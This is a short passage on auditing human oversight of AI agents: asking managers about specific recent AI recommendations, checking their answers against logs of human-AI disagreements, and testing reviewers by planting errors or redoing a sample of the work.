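Researchers would improve their surveys by asking about particular events. They could ask a manager how many AI recommendations she received last week, how many she changed, and which original documents she opened before approving the rest. Her employer could then compare her answers with its records. Deloitte recommends that organisations log every disagreement between people and AI, which would provide some of those records. If managers said they overrode 30 per cent of an agent's decisions and the log showed 3 per cent, the organisation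 would know not to rely on their word. Before telling an applicant that a person had properly checked her case, it would still have to find out how many of the agent's mistakes the managers had caught, by planting some errors or having someone redo a sample of the work.
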